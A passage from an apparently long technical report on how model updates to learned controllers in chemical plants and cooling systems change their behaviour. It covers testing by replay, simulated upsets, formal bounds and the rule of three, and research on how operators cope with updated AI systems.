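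The companies' descriptions of disturbances also differ in emphasis. Yokogawa announced that the controller had coped with rain, snow and sudden temperature changes. Two months later, according to Koul, the Yokogawa manager said that it worked almost perfectly under stable conditions, but that humans were "still very important" for recovering from disturbances. Both statements can be true if the controller handles ordinary weather and people handle rarer events. Operators would then need to know which disturbances require them to step in, and the companies have not published that information.

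### Cooling controllers with daily updates

Commercial cooling is an example of much faster updating. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-controls company, at a university and at a building with shops, homes and a clinic. OSHA's rule would not normally apply to such sites because they don't generally run the chemical processes it covers. A mistake there is more likely to waste energy or make people uncomfortable than to release a toxic chemical.

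The controller, called BCOOLER, chose settings for the chillers, pumps and cooling towers every five minutes. It searched through possible actions at each step, as MPC does, but judged them with neural networks fitted to operating data. Ten networks predicted the energy use and the later sensor readings for each of up to 100,000 candidate actions. BCOOLER kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average predicted reading, σ is the spread of the ten predictions, u is the limit and α is a caution factor, which the team set to 1. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average with a spread of 0.6. The sum is 45.2, so the controller discards the action even though the average prediction is within the limit. It usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty.

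The team refitted the networks every day on all the data collected so far. An operator returning from four days off could be working with a controller four versions newer. At a covered chemical plant, updates this frequent could require an MOC assessment and training every day. A daily briefing would soon become a formality, particularly if it covered only the fact that the parameters had changed. A stable description of the limits and exit conditions could be more useful to operators, with an alert on days when those change or there are new test findings.

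Luo and colleagues tested models before using them. Early versions had learned to ignore the controller's actions when predicting energy use, because the old rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings. So the team checked how predictions changed when, for example, one chiller ran instead of two, and compared the results with cooling experts' expectations and past data. The average score across such checks became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Luo and colleagues do not state whether every daily version had to pass.

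Other parts of the system changed too. Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so precisely, and some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. The team relaxed limits that proved too tight. They also fixed software faults, and the program that passed the controller's settings to the equipment changed several times. An operator who knew only that the model had a new version each day would not have known about these changes, some of which were easier to describe than the model updates and more useful to know about. At a chemical plant, relaxing a limit might also require a PSSR.

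### A setpoint that looked too high

When a controller makes an unusual choice, engineers can look for the cause and explain it to operators. In one case, the controller set a chiller to 47 °F even though the water leaving the plant had to stay at or below 45 °F, which would look like a mistake to an operator. Luo and colleagues found that the sensor inside the chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit applied, so a setpoint of 47 °F produced water that measured 45 °F in the pipe.

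Once engineers know this, they can explain it in a sentence and warn about its consequences. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same 47 °F setpoint would produce water 2 °F above the limit until someone intervened or the networks learned from new data. Luo and colleagues do not report this happening, but they did observe a large jump in readings after a recalibration. A plant would normally treat recalibration as routine maintenance, but with a learned controller, the person doing it should tell the board operator, because the policy may have come to depend on the sensor's error.

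In about 5% of its decisions, BCOOLER also tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, to collect more informative data. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 trials a day. Operators could mistake these trials for faults if they didn't know about them, but knowing about them might lead operators to dismiss a real fault as a trial. A marker on the screen could help them tell trials from faults. For a hazardous process, the hazard reviewers would also have to decide whether to allow such trials.

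### Exits, overrides and savings

The next table compares the building tests with Google's data-center system.

| | Google data centers | Two commercial sites |
|---|---|---|
| Model updates | Frequency not stated | Daily |
| Limits | Cloud system and local controls each check every action | 59 limits on actions and 24 on predicted readings |
| Automatic exit | A safety limit is broken | A limit is broken by more than the tolerated amount, or no permitted action exists |
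| Operator override | At any time | At any time |
| Fallback | On-site rules | The building's existing rule-based controller |
| Reported savings | About 30% | 9% and 13% |
| Operator training | Not described | Not described |

At the commercial sites, the rule-based controller ran the equipment by default, and the learned controller took over only when an operator turned a switch. If either company disabled the learned controller by hand, someone at Trane had to turn the switch again. This requirement gives people a chance to ask why the controller was off before they turn it back on. Both systems also had a fallback that could run the equipment automatically, which Yokkaichi lacked for its two valves.

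Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the controller's settings stayed within the limits on actions, but they could not guarantee the limits on readings, because they could only predict the resulting temperatures and flows. They tolerated small violations, and the learned controller kept readings within their limits about as often as the rule-based one did. A chemical plant could accept this for a comfort or efficiency target, but it would need a separate interlock for a limit that prevents a release.

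The comparison behind the savings at the two sites was reasonably careful. The learned and rule-based controllers alternated daily for three months, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, excluding the first two hours after each handover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 9% saving to the university and the 13% to the mixed-use building, and it describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. Savings rose during the test, but Luo and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from the effects of software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

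Google's figures are harder to interpret. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months of direct control, as the system collected more data. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives savings of around 40% for the earlier advisory system. The gap between 30% and 40% does not show that direct control performed worse, because the two figures may use different baselines and Google had deliberately given the direct controller narrower limits.

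The 2026 survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it might be better described as predictive control. Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm was similar to Google's. For the people supervising the system, its classification matters less than the fact that neural networks fitted to a growing body of data influenced every action. Google's operators were surprised too, and one said it was "amazing" to see the system use winter conditions to make colder water than usual.

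### ENEOS and Preferred Networks at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, which belongs to the same group as ENEOS Materials, uses a separate AI system at its Kawasaki refinery. It developed the system with Preferred Networks, a Japanese machine-learning company. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) announced a two-day trial on a butadiene extraction unit. According to ENEOS (2023), the system has run that unit continuously since January 2023, using data from 363 sensors to adjust nine valves at once.

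A version for a crude oil distillation unit followed in January 2024. It adjusts 13 valves (Indian Chemical News, *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation*, 2024) and monitors up to 930 sensors (ENEOS, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Controlling either unit is therefore a much larger problem than controlling the two valves at Yokkaichi. ENEOS's 2023 announcement does not describe the system as reinforcement learning, so the system may work quite differently from FKDPP.

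That announcement mentions repeated tests between the two-day trial and continuous operation, but not a safety review, operator training, a fallback or how often engineers update the models. In METI's casebook, ENEOS described alternating between developing the model and trying it in the plant, which would give operators a series of versions to work with. According to the casebook, field staff also wanted AI that people other than its developers could easily update. Easier updates would let a plant correct problems sooner, but they could also make it easier to install a new version before every shift has been told about it.

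ENEOS wants the system to reduce its dependence on operators' varying skills. That is an understandable aim for a company losing experienced staff, but operators still have to take over nine or 13 valves if the system stops. ENEOS may well train them for this and review every new version without saying so, since press releases about energy and efficiency seldom cover such matters. Without a published account, other plants cannot copy what ENEOS did or learn from anything that went wrong.

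## What a model update changes and what testing can show

Before anyone can brief a shift on a new version of a learned controller, engineers have to find out how it differs from the old one. Comparing the two parameter files helps little, so they have to run both versions and compare their behavior.

### More than ten billion combinations

A computer that ran a small network on a million combinations a second could try all ten billion combinations in the earlier example, which had ten readings with ten possible values each, in under three hours. But ten levels are too few to tell 60% from 63%, and with a hundred levels per reading the same computer would need about three million years. Even the coarse search would leave engineers with ten billion pairs of valve positions to condense into something an operator could use.

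A list of single moves would also leave out feedback, because each move changes the conditions for the next one. Suppose the level is 60%, and the old version opens the bottoms valve by 8 points while the new one opens it by 5. A minute later, the level might be 58% under the old version and 59% under the new one, so the two would then respond to different readings. A controller that acts every 30 seconds makes 120 moves an hour, and over that time a small difference may fade or may grow into an upset that nobody would have predicted from the single moves.

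### Policy churn

When a neural network learns from one set of conditions, its behavior can also change in others. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in two reinforcement-learning programs, DoubleDQN and a variant of R2D2, on 15 Atari video games with three learning runs each. Both programs estimate the value of every action, such as moving left or firing, and prefer the one with the highest value. The researchers measured the share of game situations in which the preferred action changed after a single learning step.

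A single update step changed the preferred action in about 9% of situations on average for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Each DoubleDQN step used only 32 moments of play. The researchers had asked more than 50 specialists how many steps it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of situations. Their median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

Much of this churn did not improve the programs' play. Late in learning, when scores had leveled off, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of situations per step. Schaul and colleagues point out that many different policies can earn the same score, for example when two routes lead to the same place. Two versions of a level controller might hold the level equally well, one with small, frequent valve movements and the other with large, rare ones. A board operator would see the difference on the first shift, but the average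 level error would not show it.

Churn stayed high when the researchers kept the data fixed and fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear model. They think churn requires both a network in which any adjustment can affect its output in every situation and a noisy learning process.

These percentages do not measure what happens when a plant installs a new version. A model update may follow many thousands of learning steps, and the changes from each step cannot simply be added up, because an action that changes at one step may change back at the next. The games also offer at most 18 separate actions, so the percentages count every switch as a full change, whereas a new version might open a valve by 8.1 points instead of 8. A plant can also test a new version and reject it. The study does give engineers reason not to assume that a small amount of further learning leaves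 the rest of a policy unchanged.

That point also holds for methods closer to process control. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) reports churn in TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that choose continuous actions, when they controlled simulated robots. Brandner and Lucia used the same two algorithms on their simulated reactor. Tang and Berseth reduced churn by penalizing changes in the network's output on data outside the current batch, and this often improved learning. However, their penalty compares the network with itself one training step earlier. A supplier who wanted a new version to stay close to the one operators know would have to penalize differences from that version instead, which might preserve some of its faults.

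Training a controller on more records of good operation does not guarantee that it will improve. Schaul and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a copy of a successful game-playing program continued to learn from data that the original generated. The copy's performance could become unstable or even collapse, apparently because it never got to try its own choices and correct them. A plant controller refitted only on its predecessor's records is in a similar position, although results from games do not show how likely it is to get worse.

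### Same data, different controller

Chance also affects what a controller learns. Training uses random numbers to set the network's starting parameters and to pick actions to try, and engineers fix the sequence with a number called a seed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed gave learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports that Agarwal and colleagues, using five runs per task on a set of Atari games, found that a meaningless change looked beneficial in about half of comparisons.

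The effect of the random seed used in training varies between methods. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares learned controllers for a low-cost robot arm. For one method, controllers trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds differed no more than expected by chance. For another, the seed affected whether the arm started moving at all. Even the same saved controller scored differently when tested again. A plant that retrains its controller with the same data and settings may therefore get a different controller, so keeping them unchanged is not enough to classify the new controller as a replacement in kind.

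For process control, Li and Lee (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions*, compared successive versions of a controller on a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The controller had to hold the concentration of a product that itself reacts further into something unwanted. It combined model predictive control (MPC) over a short horizon with a learned estimate of the costs beyond that horizon:

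estimated later cost = μ + κσ

Here μ is the average estimate, σ is its uncertainty and κ is a caution factor. In each round, Li and Lee ran the current version through random disturbances, refitted the estimate and tested the resulting candidate. They rejected any candidate with a higher average error than the best version so far. The table shows their results for κ = 3, where error is the sum of squared deviations from the target.

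| Seed | Error of MPC alone | Error of final version | Reduction (rounded) | Rounds to final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 0.46 | 86% | 7 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 82% | 5 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 0.47 | 78% | 6 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.42 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.52 | 79% | 5 |

The improvement is large for every seed. But the error of MPC alone, which involves no learning, also ranged from 1.81 to 3.20 because the test conditions differed between seeds. If an old version and a new one are tested under different disturbances, they could easily appear to differ when they do not. Li and Lee avoided this by testing every version under the same conditions within a seed.

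In runs with less cautious settings and no rejection of candidates, the error rose and fell from one version to the next. With seed 3, one version reached an error of 0.39, better than the 0.47 in the table, but only after several setbacks. A plant that installed each version in turn would sometimes have replaced a better controller with a worse one. Because the screened runs also used more cautious settings, the experiment cannot show how much of their steadier progress came from screening.

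A plant could copy the screening rule but would need to add to it. The score is an average over five simulated runs, so a new version can pass even if it does much worse in one of them. For example, if the old version had an error of 1 in every run, a new version with errors of 0.5 in four runs and 2.5 in the fifth would pass with an average of 0.9. The score also leaves out how much the controller moves the flow, which is what an operator sees. Finally, every round uses the same disturbances, so a version can become good at handling those in particular. The plant should also test the final candidate on disturbances that were not used to develop it.

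### Replaying plant records

The easiest way to compare two versions is to run both on the same recorded plant data, which tests them on real readings without sending their outputs to the valve. The largest disagreements also make a good first draft of a difference briefing. If the new version proposes a much smaller valve opening whenever the feed is cold, operators can learn that in one sentence, even if nobody knows the reason.

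Engineers can adapt Tang and Berseth's measure of churn, which averages the change in output over a reference set of inputs. Suppose the old version proposes valve positions of 40%, 45% and 50% in three recorded situations, and the new one proposes 41%, 45% and 56%. The average change is 2.3 percentage points, but operators will notice the 6-point change in the third situation, so the engineers should report the largest changes as well. They should also check for situations where the old version did well and the new one does badly, which compatibility scores are designed to count.

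Replay cannot show how the plant would have behaved under the new version. For example, when the update makes the valve start to open at a level of 63% instead of 60%, the records seldom include levels as high as 63%, because the old version had already opened the valve at 60%. Replay would show that the new version keeps the valve shut at 60%, but the records might contain too few higher readings to show when it opens the valve. They also contain few upsets if the plant has been running well.

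### Simulated upsets

On a simulator, each version's actions affect the next readings, so engineers can see how the simulated column behaves under the new version. They can test both versions with the same feed surge, stuck transmitter or loss of steam and compare the highest level, the recovery time and the number of alarms.

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, list the difficulties that a controller should face in testing, including disturbances, noise, limits on valves and motors, and errors in the process model. They recommend measuring how hard the controller works its equipment as well as how closely it follows the target, because perfect tracking has little practical value if it overworks the equipment. The amount of valve movement is also a large part of what normal control looks like to operators.

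The controller has usually learned on a simulator too, and testing it on the same one won't reveal that simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator leaves out the inverse response in the reboiler, where adding heat makes the level rise before it falls. Both versions could pass every test, and the board operator would be the first to see how the new version handles an inverse response. Li and Lee note that more simulated runs reduce sampling error but cannot remove the bias from a mismatch between model and plant. Engineers can reduce this risk by varying uncertain values, such as how fast the valve responds, when they repeat the upsets, and by checking the simulator against plant data.

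### Proving bounds for small networks

Formal verification covers every input within a stated range, including those nobody has tried. Instead of running the network on one reading at a time, the engineer calculates what range of outputs a whole range of readings could produce. A tiny network with two inner units shows how this works. Let e be the level's distance above its setpoint, in percentage points, and let the valve position in percent be

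u = 50 + 2·max(0, e) − max(0, e − 4)

If e lies between 0 and 10, the second term lies between 0 and 20, and the last term subtracts between 0 and 6. The valve position must therefore lie between 44% and 70%. These bounds are proven but loose, because they combine the lowest value of one term with the highest of the other, which cannot occur together. The true range is 50% to 64%. Splitting the range of e into smaller pieces brings the bounds closer to the true range, but each piece needs its own calculation, and with ten readings the number of pieces grows quickly.

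Engineers can also bound the difference between the two versions by combining them in one calculation. For example, they might prove that the two valve positions never differ by more than 5 points while the readings stay in their normal ranges. Operators could use that limit, and engineers could prove it without understanding either policy.

To bound the level as well as the valve, the calculation has to include a model of the column and follow the range of possible levels from one step to the next. Any looseness in the bounds carries over into the following step. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) notes that much of the work on verification had examined networks in isolation, and that bounds for feedback loops were hard to keep tight with a reasonable amount of computation. A network with 3,253 parameters, like the one in the earlier example, is a much more promising candidate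 for this kind of verification than a system that searches thousands of actions with ten networks. Any errors in the model of the column also carry over into the proof.

### The rule of three

Most testing will consist of a limited number of simulated upsets. Suppose engineers run 300, and the level never reaches 70%. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but the engineers can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

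If each trial has the same probability p of failing, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. To lower it to 0.01%, the engineers would need 30,000 clean trials.

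Published tests are often much smaller. Brandner and Lucia tested their controllers from 50 starting conditions, and 50 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. Each of Li and Lee's scores comes from five runs, which is too few for the approximation, and the exact formula gives a bound of 45%. The Yokkaichi controller ran for 35 days without a takeover. This would give a bound of about 8% per day if the days were independent trials, but days in a single winter are not independent.

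The rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the plant will meet. Testing three hundred small variations on one feed surge gives little evidence about how the controller will handle a stuck transmitter. If engineers deliberately include many rare upsets, which is sensible, the 1% figure applies to that mix of conditions and not to ordinary operation. The rule also assumes that the simulator shows a failure whenever the plant would have one, and no number of simulator trials can check that.

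The trials must also be new to the controller. If engineers find a failure, refit the network and repeat the same 300 upsets until the controller passes them all, that result no longer supports the bound. Trials of the old version also cannot count toward the new one, because they tested a different policy. Frequent updates give more versions a chance to pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials, so if a plant tested 60 such versions over five years of monthly updates, about three would pass.

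Operators can still use the result if someone words it carefully. Whoever briefs them could say which upsets the engineers simulated, that the level stayed below 70% in all 300 runs, and that nobody tested the controller with the feed below half its normal rate. Saying only that the controller "passed all its tests" encourages operators to trust it too much.

### The argument from hard limits

One could argue that a plant does not need to know what the policy will do, as long as the operating envelope limits the valve and an independent interlock stops the feed in time to keep the outcome safe. Suppose the level can rise by at most 2 points a minute with the valve at its worst permitted position and the feed at its maximum. If the interlock acts at 70% and takes two minutes to stop the feed, the level peaks at 74% at most. If the reboiler floods only above 85%, no policy within the envelope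 can flood it. Some of the verification methods described in *Neural Network Verification in Control* similarly assume that the network could give its most extreme output in every situation.

For the hazard it covers, this argument is better evidence than any number of simulated upsets. It still holds after a model update, as long as the envelope, the interlock and the column stay the same. Engineers can explain it fully to operators, who can then rely on it without understanding the network.

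But the limits must be hard. A penalty in the reward is not enough, and neither is a soft constraint, which a controller may violate in exchange for a penalty. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025), which also uses a simulated reactor, warns that even the best possible policy may slightly violate soft constraints. The interlock also needs its own transmitter, because otherwise a single false reading could both mislead the controller and disable the interlock. The argument covers only hazards that have a set limit, so a level interlock does not protect against a dangerous composition at a normal level.

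Even if the limits are sound, a model update can change how often the plant depends on them. Suppose the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the old version lets the level reach 70% once in ten years, the protection fails about once in 1,000 years. If the new version does so once a month, the protection fails about once in eight years, although the envelope and the interlock are the same. Each successful stop also interrupts production and leads to a restart, during which incidents are more frequent. Operators may come to see the interlock as a nuisance and look for ways around it, as they did at Bayer.

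A plant that relies on hard limits should test how often each version of the controller would trigger the interlock. If the hazard review assumed one demand on the interlock in ten years, then by the rule of three, engineers would need to run each version for about 30 simulated years without a demand to support that figure with 95% confidence.

Hard limits also do not keep operators from being surprised. An operator who is out of practice at manual control may see that the valve has not opened by the time the level reaches 60%, take over needlessly, and push the level to 70%.

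## Experiments on people whose AI system is updated

An operator who takes over because the valve is still shut at 60% is applying a lesson learned from the old version of the controller. Researchers have studied what happens to such lessons after an update, but their participants were mostly people recruited online and paid to do short computer tasks, and none was running a plant.

### A more accurate adviser and a lower score

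Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied people who decide whether to accept a computer's advice (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019; shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019). Their example is a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to the hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it for them, so she may make mistakes that she would have avoided with the old version.

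To test this, the researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game set on an assembly line. Each worker labeled 150 objects as defective or not defective. For each object, a simulated AI called Marvin suggested a label. The worker could accept the suggestion or choose "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The researchers set the true labels at random, so workers could not learn to label the objects on their own. They could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance on blue squares.

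Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. After the 75th object, the researchers installed a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of workers, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For another, the update added no new errors, so a version that had failed on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. For the third group, the new version also failed on some objects that the old one had labeled correctly.

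Workers whose update added no new errors scored higher afterward. Those whose update added new errors scored lower than workers who had received no update, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate.

The payoffs make this possible. Suppose a worker has learned the old pattern perfectly. Out of 100 objects, the worker accepts 80 suggestions, computes the other 20 and earns $3.20. If the new version's 15 errors all fall among the 80 objects that the worker still accepts, the worker has 65 gains and 15 losses and earns only 20 cents. If the errors all fall among the 20 that the worker computes, earnings stay at $3.20 and can rise to $3.40 once the worker notices five more objects that are safe to accept. The update can therefore raise earnings by at most 20 cents, but can reduce them by up to $3 until the worker learns the new pattern.

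The size of this effect depends on the payoffs, which Bansal and colleagues set to imitate high-stakes decisions. Their workshop paper also doesn't report how many workers took part. The results are therefore better evidence that updating a system to be more accurate can do harm than of how much harm to expect.

Unlike these workers, operators know the process, so they can tell from a level of 66% and rising that something is wrong, whatever the controller's record. This should make them less dependent on old expectations. However, the workers learned the result of every decision immediately, and their scores settled again before the game ended. An operator may wait years for an upset in which the new version behaves differently, and until then nothing corrects the old expectation.

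### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what the old version did correctly:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose engineers test both versions on 100 cases. The old version is right on 80 and the new one on 90, including 75 of those 80. The score is 75/80, or about 94%. The new version has corrected 15 of the old version's 20 errors and added five new ones. A report that gave only the accuracies would show a gain of 10 points but not the five new errors. With the same accuracies, both versions could be right on as few as 70 cases or as many as 80, so the score could range from 87.5% to 100%.

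Compatibility scores can be much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples, then new ones on 5,000, to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default or a hospital patient would die. Every new classifier performed better than the one it replaced, but the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. At 40%, the new classifier was wrong in 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change, so a routine model update at a plant might score much higher.

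The score counts every new error equally, but some errors surprise people more than others. If operators already switch to the fallback whenever the feed is very low, new errors at low feed will lower the score without surprising anyone. A single new error where every shift relies on the controller could be worse than all of those. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish an update that adds no new errors from one that adds none where a particular person trusted the system. A plant can ask its operators where they trust the controller.

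A valve position is seldom simply right or wrong, so engineers could score a level controller on whole simulated upsets. A run might count as a success if the level stays below 66%. But an update that makes the valve open at a level of 63% instead of 60% could still score 100%, and operators who expect it to open at 60% would take over needlessly.

### Penalizing new errors

Machine learning usually fits a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. The old version plays no part in this calculation. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that brings it in:

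total loss = L + λD

L is the ordinary loss. D equals L if the old version got the case right and is zero otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, L is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. With λ set to 1, the total loss, L + λD, is 1.02 for a case that the old version got right and 0.51 for one that it got wrong. Avoiding a new error therefore reduces the total loss more than correcting an old one does.

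In the three prediction tasks, the researchers could use the penalty to raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further made the new classifier noticeably less accurate. They expect users to need less retraining after a more compatible update, particularly if someone also explains what has changed.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users. The gains ranged from about 4% for some users to about 60% for one. Since a plant can't give each operator a separate controller, it can instead adapt its briefing to what each shift has come to rely on.

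### Negative flips

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define a negative flip as a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips, which is 5% in the example of 100 cases. In their study, two image-classification networks with the same design and data but different random starting parameters were both 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of images without any gain in accuracy.

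The next table shows the results of several ways of reducing negative flips when the researchers trained a smaller network twice on the same data. The old version's error rate was 30.24%, except in the last row, where both versions were averages of 16 networks and the old version's rate was 26.07%.

| Method | Error rate of new version | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| No special measure | 30.29% | 6.44% |
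| Extra weight on images the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitation of the old version on all images | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Average of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation pulls the new version's outputs toward the old version's on every image, but six times as hard on images that the old version got right. It removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips but raised the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers made the extra pull much stronger, both the error rate and the number of negative flips increased.

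The method that adds extra weight uses the same penalty as Bansal and colleagues, but it barely helped here. On a second set of images, it raised negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07%. The plant therefore still has to count new errors, even if a supplier says that its fitting method penalizes them.

Averaging 16 networks worked best, but Yan and colleagues consider it impractical for large image services because every network has to run each time. The extra computation would matter less for a small level controller that acts every 30 seconds. However, they did not test averages of control actions, and averaging two reasonable valve movements may not produce a reasonable one.

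Starting the new version from the old one's parameters did not prevent negative flips either, which fits the findings on policy churn. The flips tended to occur on images with high estimated uncertainty, but the estimate did not separate them clearly from other images. A warning light based on such an estimate would probably miss some new errors and come on in many cases without one.

An update can lose robustness that the old version had, as well as accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes these losses of robustness as "robustness negative flips". Research on reducing ordinary negative flips also continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

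An overall rate of negative flips can hide the cases that matter most to a plant. If 1% of the test runs are negative flips, they could be scattered among small feed changes, or they could include every loss of steam. Engineers should report negative flips separately for each kind of upset.

### When nobody announces the update

If a plant does not announce an update, its operators have to notice the change themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice such changes. They recruited 252 people online to search a collection of American Civil War portraits for other photos of the same person, using face recognition software. Over eight searches, the software switched at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. The new model returned an average of 20 candidates, compared with 378 for the old one, and ranked correct matches much higher.

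After each search from the second onward, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it had not.

The photo usually changed between searches too, so participants could not easily tell whether odd results came from the model or the photo. Operators have a similar problem when the feed or the weather changes around the time of an update. But they have spent many shifts with the old version, while the participants had only a few minutes with either model. Operators at Yokkaichi did notice unfamiliar valve movements. It is less clear whether operators could tell an update from an ordinary disturbance, and the photo experiment gives little reason to think they could.

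The better model helped participants only a little. They found about 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% in the old model's, and their rate of false matches was about the same.

Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a Civil War photo website for two weeks. They could switch between the two models and knew that one was new, but not how it differed. They developed conflicting theories. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another believed the old one took in a wider range of features. One found the old model slower, although both took the same time. Ten users of a photo website are a small sample, but a plant that announces only "version 8 is now running" should expect operators on different shifts to develop different theories about the controller.

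Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this kind of problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behavior. He also points out that copies of a system can come to behave differently if developers update them separately. An operator who covers two columns could learn what is normal from one controller and then misjudge the other. Hatherley discusses several remedies, including compatible updates, and finds limits or risks in each. His article is a philosophical argument and cites Bansal and colleagues as evidence that updates can reduce performance, so it does not independently confirm their result.

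### Showing where two policies disagree

Engineers who want to show operators the difference between two versions have to choose a few situations from a huge number. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) developed a program called DISAGREEMENTS to choose them.

The program runs one policy in a simulator and works out at each step what the other policy would have done. When the two actions differ, the program runs the second policy for a few steps and records where it ends up, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the first policy. After ten runs, the policies swap roles, because each may lead to situations that the other would never reach.

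This usually produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them:

importance = |V(A) − V(B)|

A and B are the situations the two policies end up in, and V is the sum of both policies' estimates of how good a situation is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two versions of the level controller disagree when the level is 60%. Ten minutes later, one has brought the level to 52% and the other has let it reach 66%. If V is 1.7 for the first result and 0.9 for the second, the importance is 0.8. If both had ended up in the same situation, the importance would be zero, however differently they had moved the valve. The program then makes a video of the five most important disagreements, showing both policies at once and limiting the overlap between clips.

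Amitai and Amir compared these videos with those from an earlier program, HIGHLIGHTS, which makes a separate video for each policy. HIGHLIGHTS picks moments when the policy's best action is worth much more than its second best. Two good policies may do the same thing at such moments, so their videos can look alike even if the policies differ elsewhere.

In the first experiment, 74 online workers watched either videos of disagreements between two computer players or separate videos of each, then chose the better player. The game was Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The workers judged all three pairings of players whose average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Those who saw disagreements chose the better player significantly more often for every pair. Some of those who saw separate videos thought the strongest player was indecisive, possibly because one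 clip showed its frog jumping between logs. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence, so confidence was a poor guide to who had understood the players.

The second experiment is closer to what operators need. Forty-five workers watched both kinds of video of simulated cars on a highway and answered questions about how the cars drove, such as which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. For one pair of cars, workers did significantly better with the disagreement videos, but mainly because the separate videos happened to show one car only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, the disagreement videos had no clear advantage. In some of those clips, a car designed to keep its distance drove fast because the lane ahead was empty, which made it look less careful than it was. There is therefore good evidence that the method shows people which policy performs better, but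 much weaker evidence that it teaches them how each one behaves.

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same procedure to collect disagreements and explain what two policies prefer. The procedure counts any difference in action as a disagreement, even valve positions of 8% and 8.1%, so engineers using it for a level controller would have to set a threshold, such as 3 percentage points. They would also have to start some runs with a stuck transmitter or a loss of steam, because the procedure finds disagreements only in situations that the simulator reaches.

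The ranking also leaves out disagreements that lead to the same result, so engineers would have to add the cases with the largest differences in valve movement, as they would when replaying plant records.

### Recognizing a harmful update

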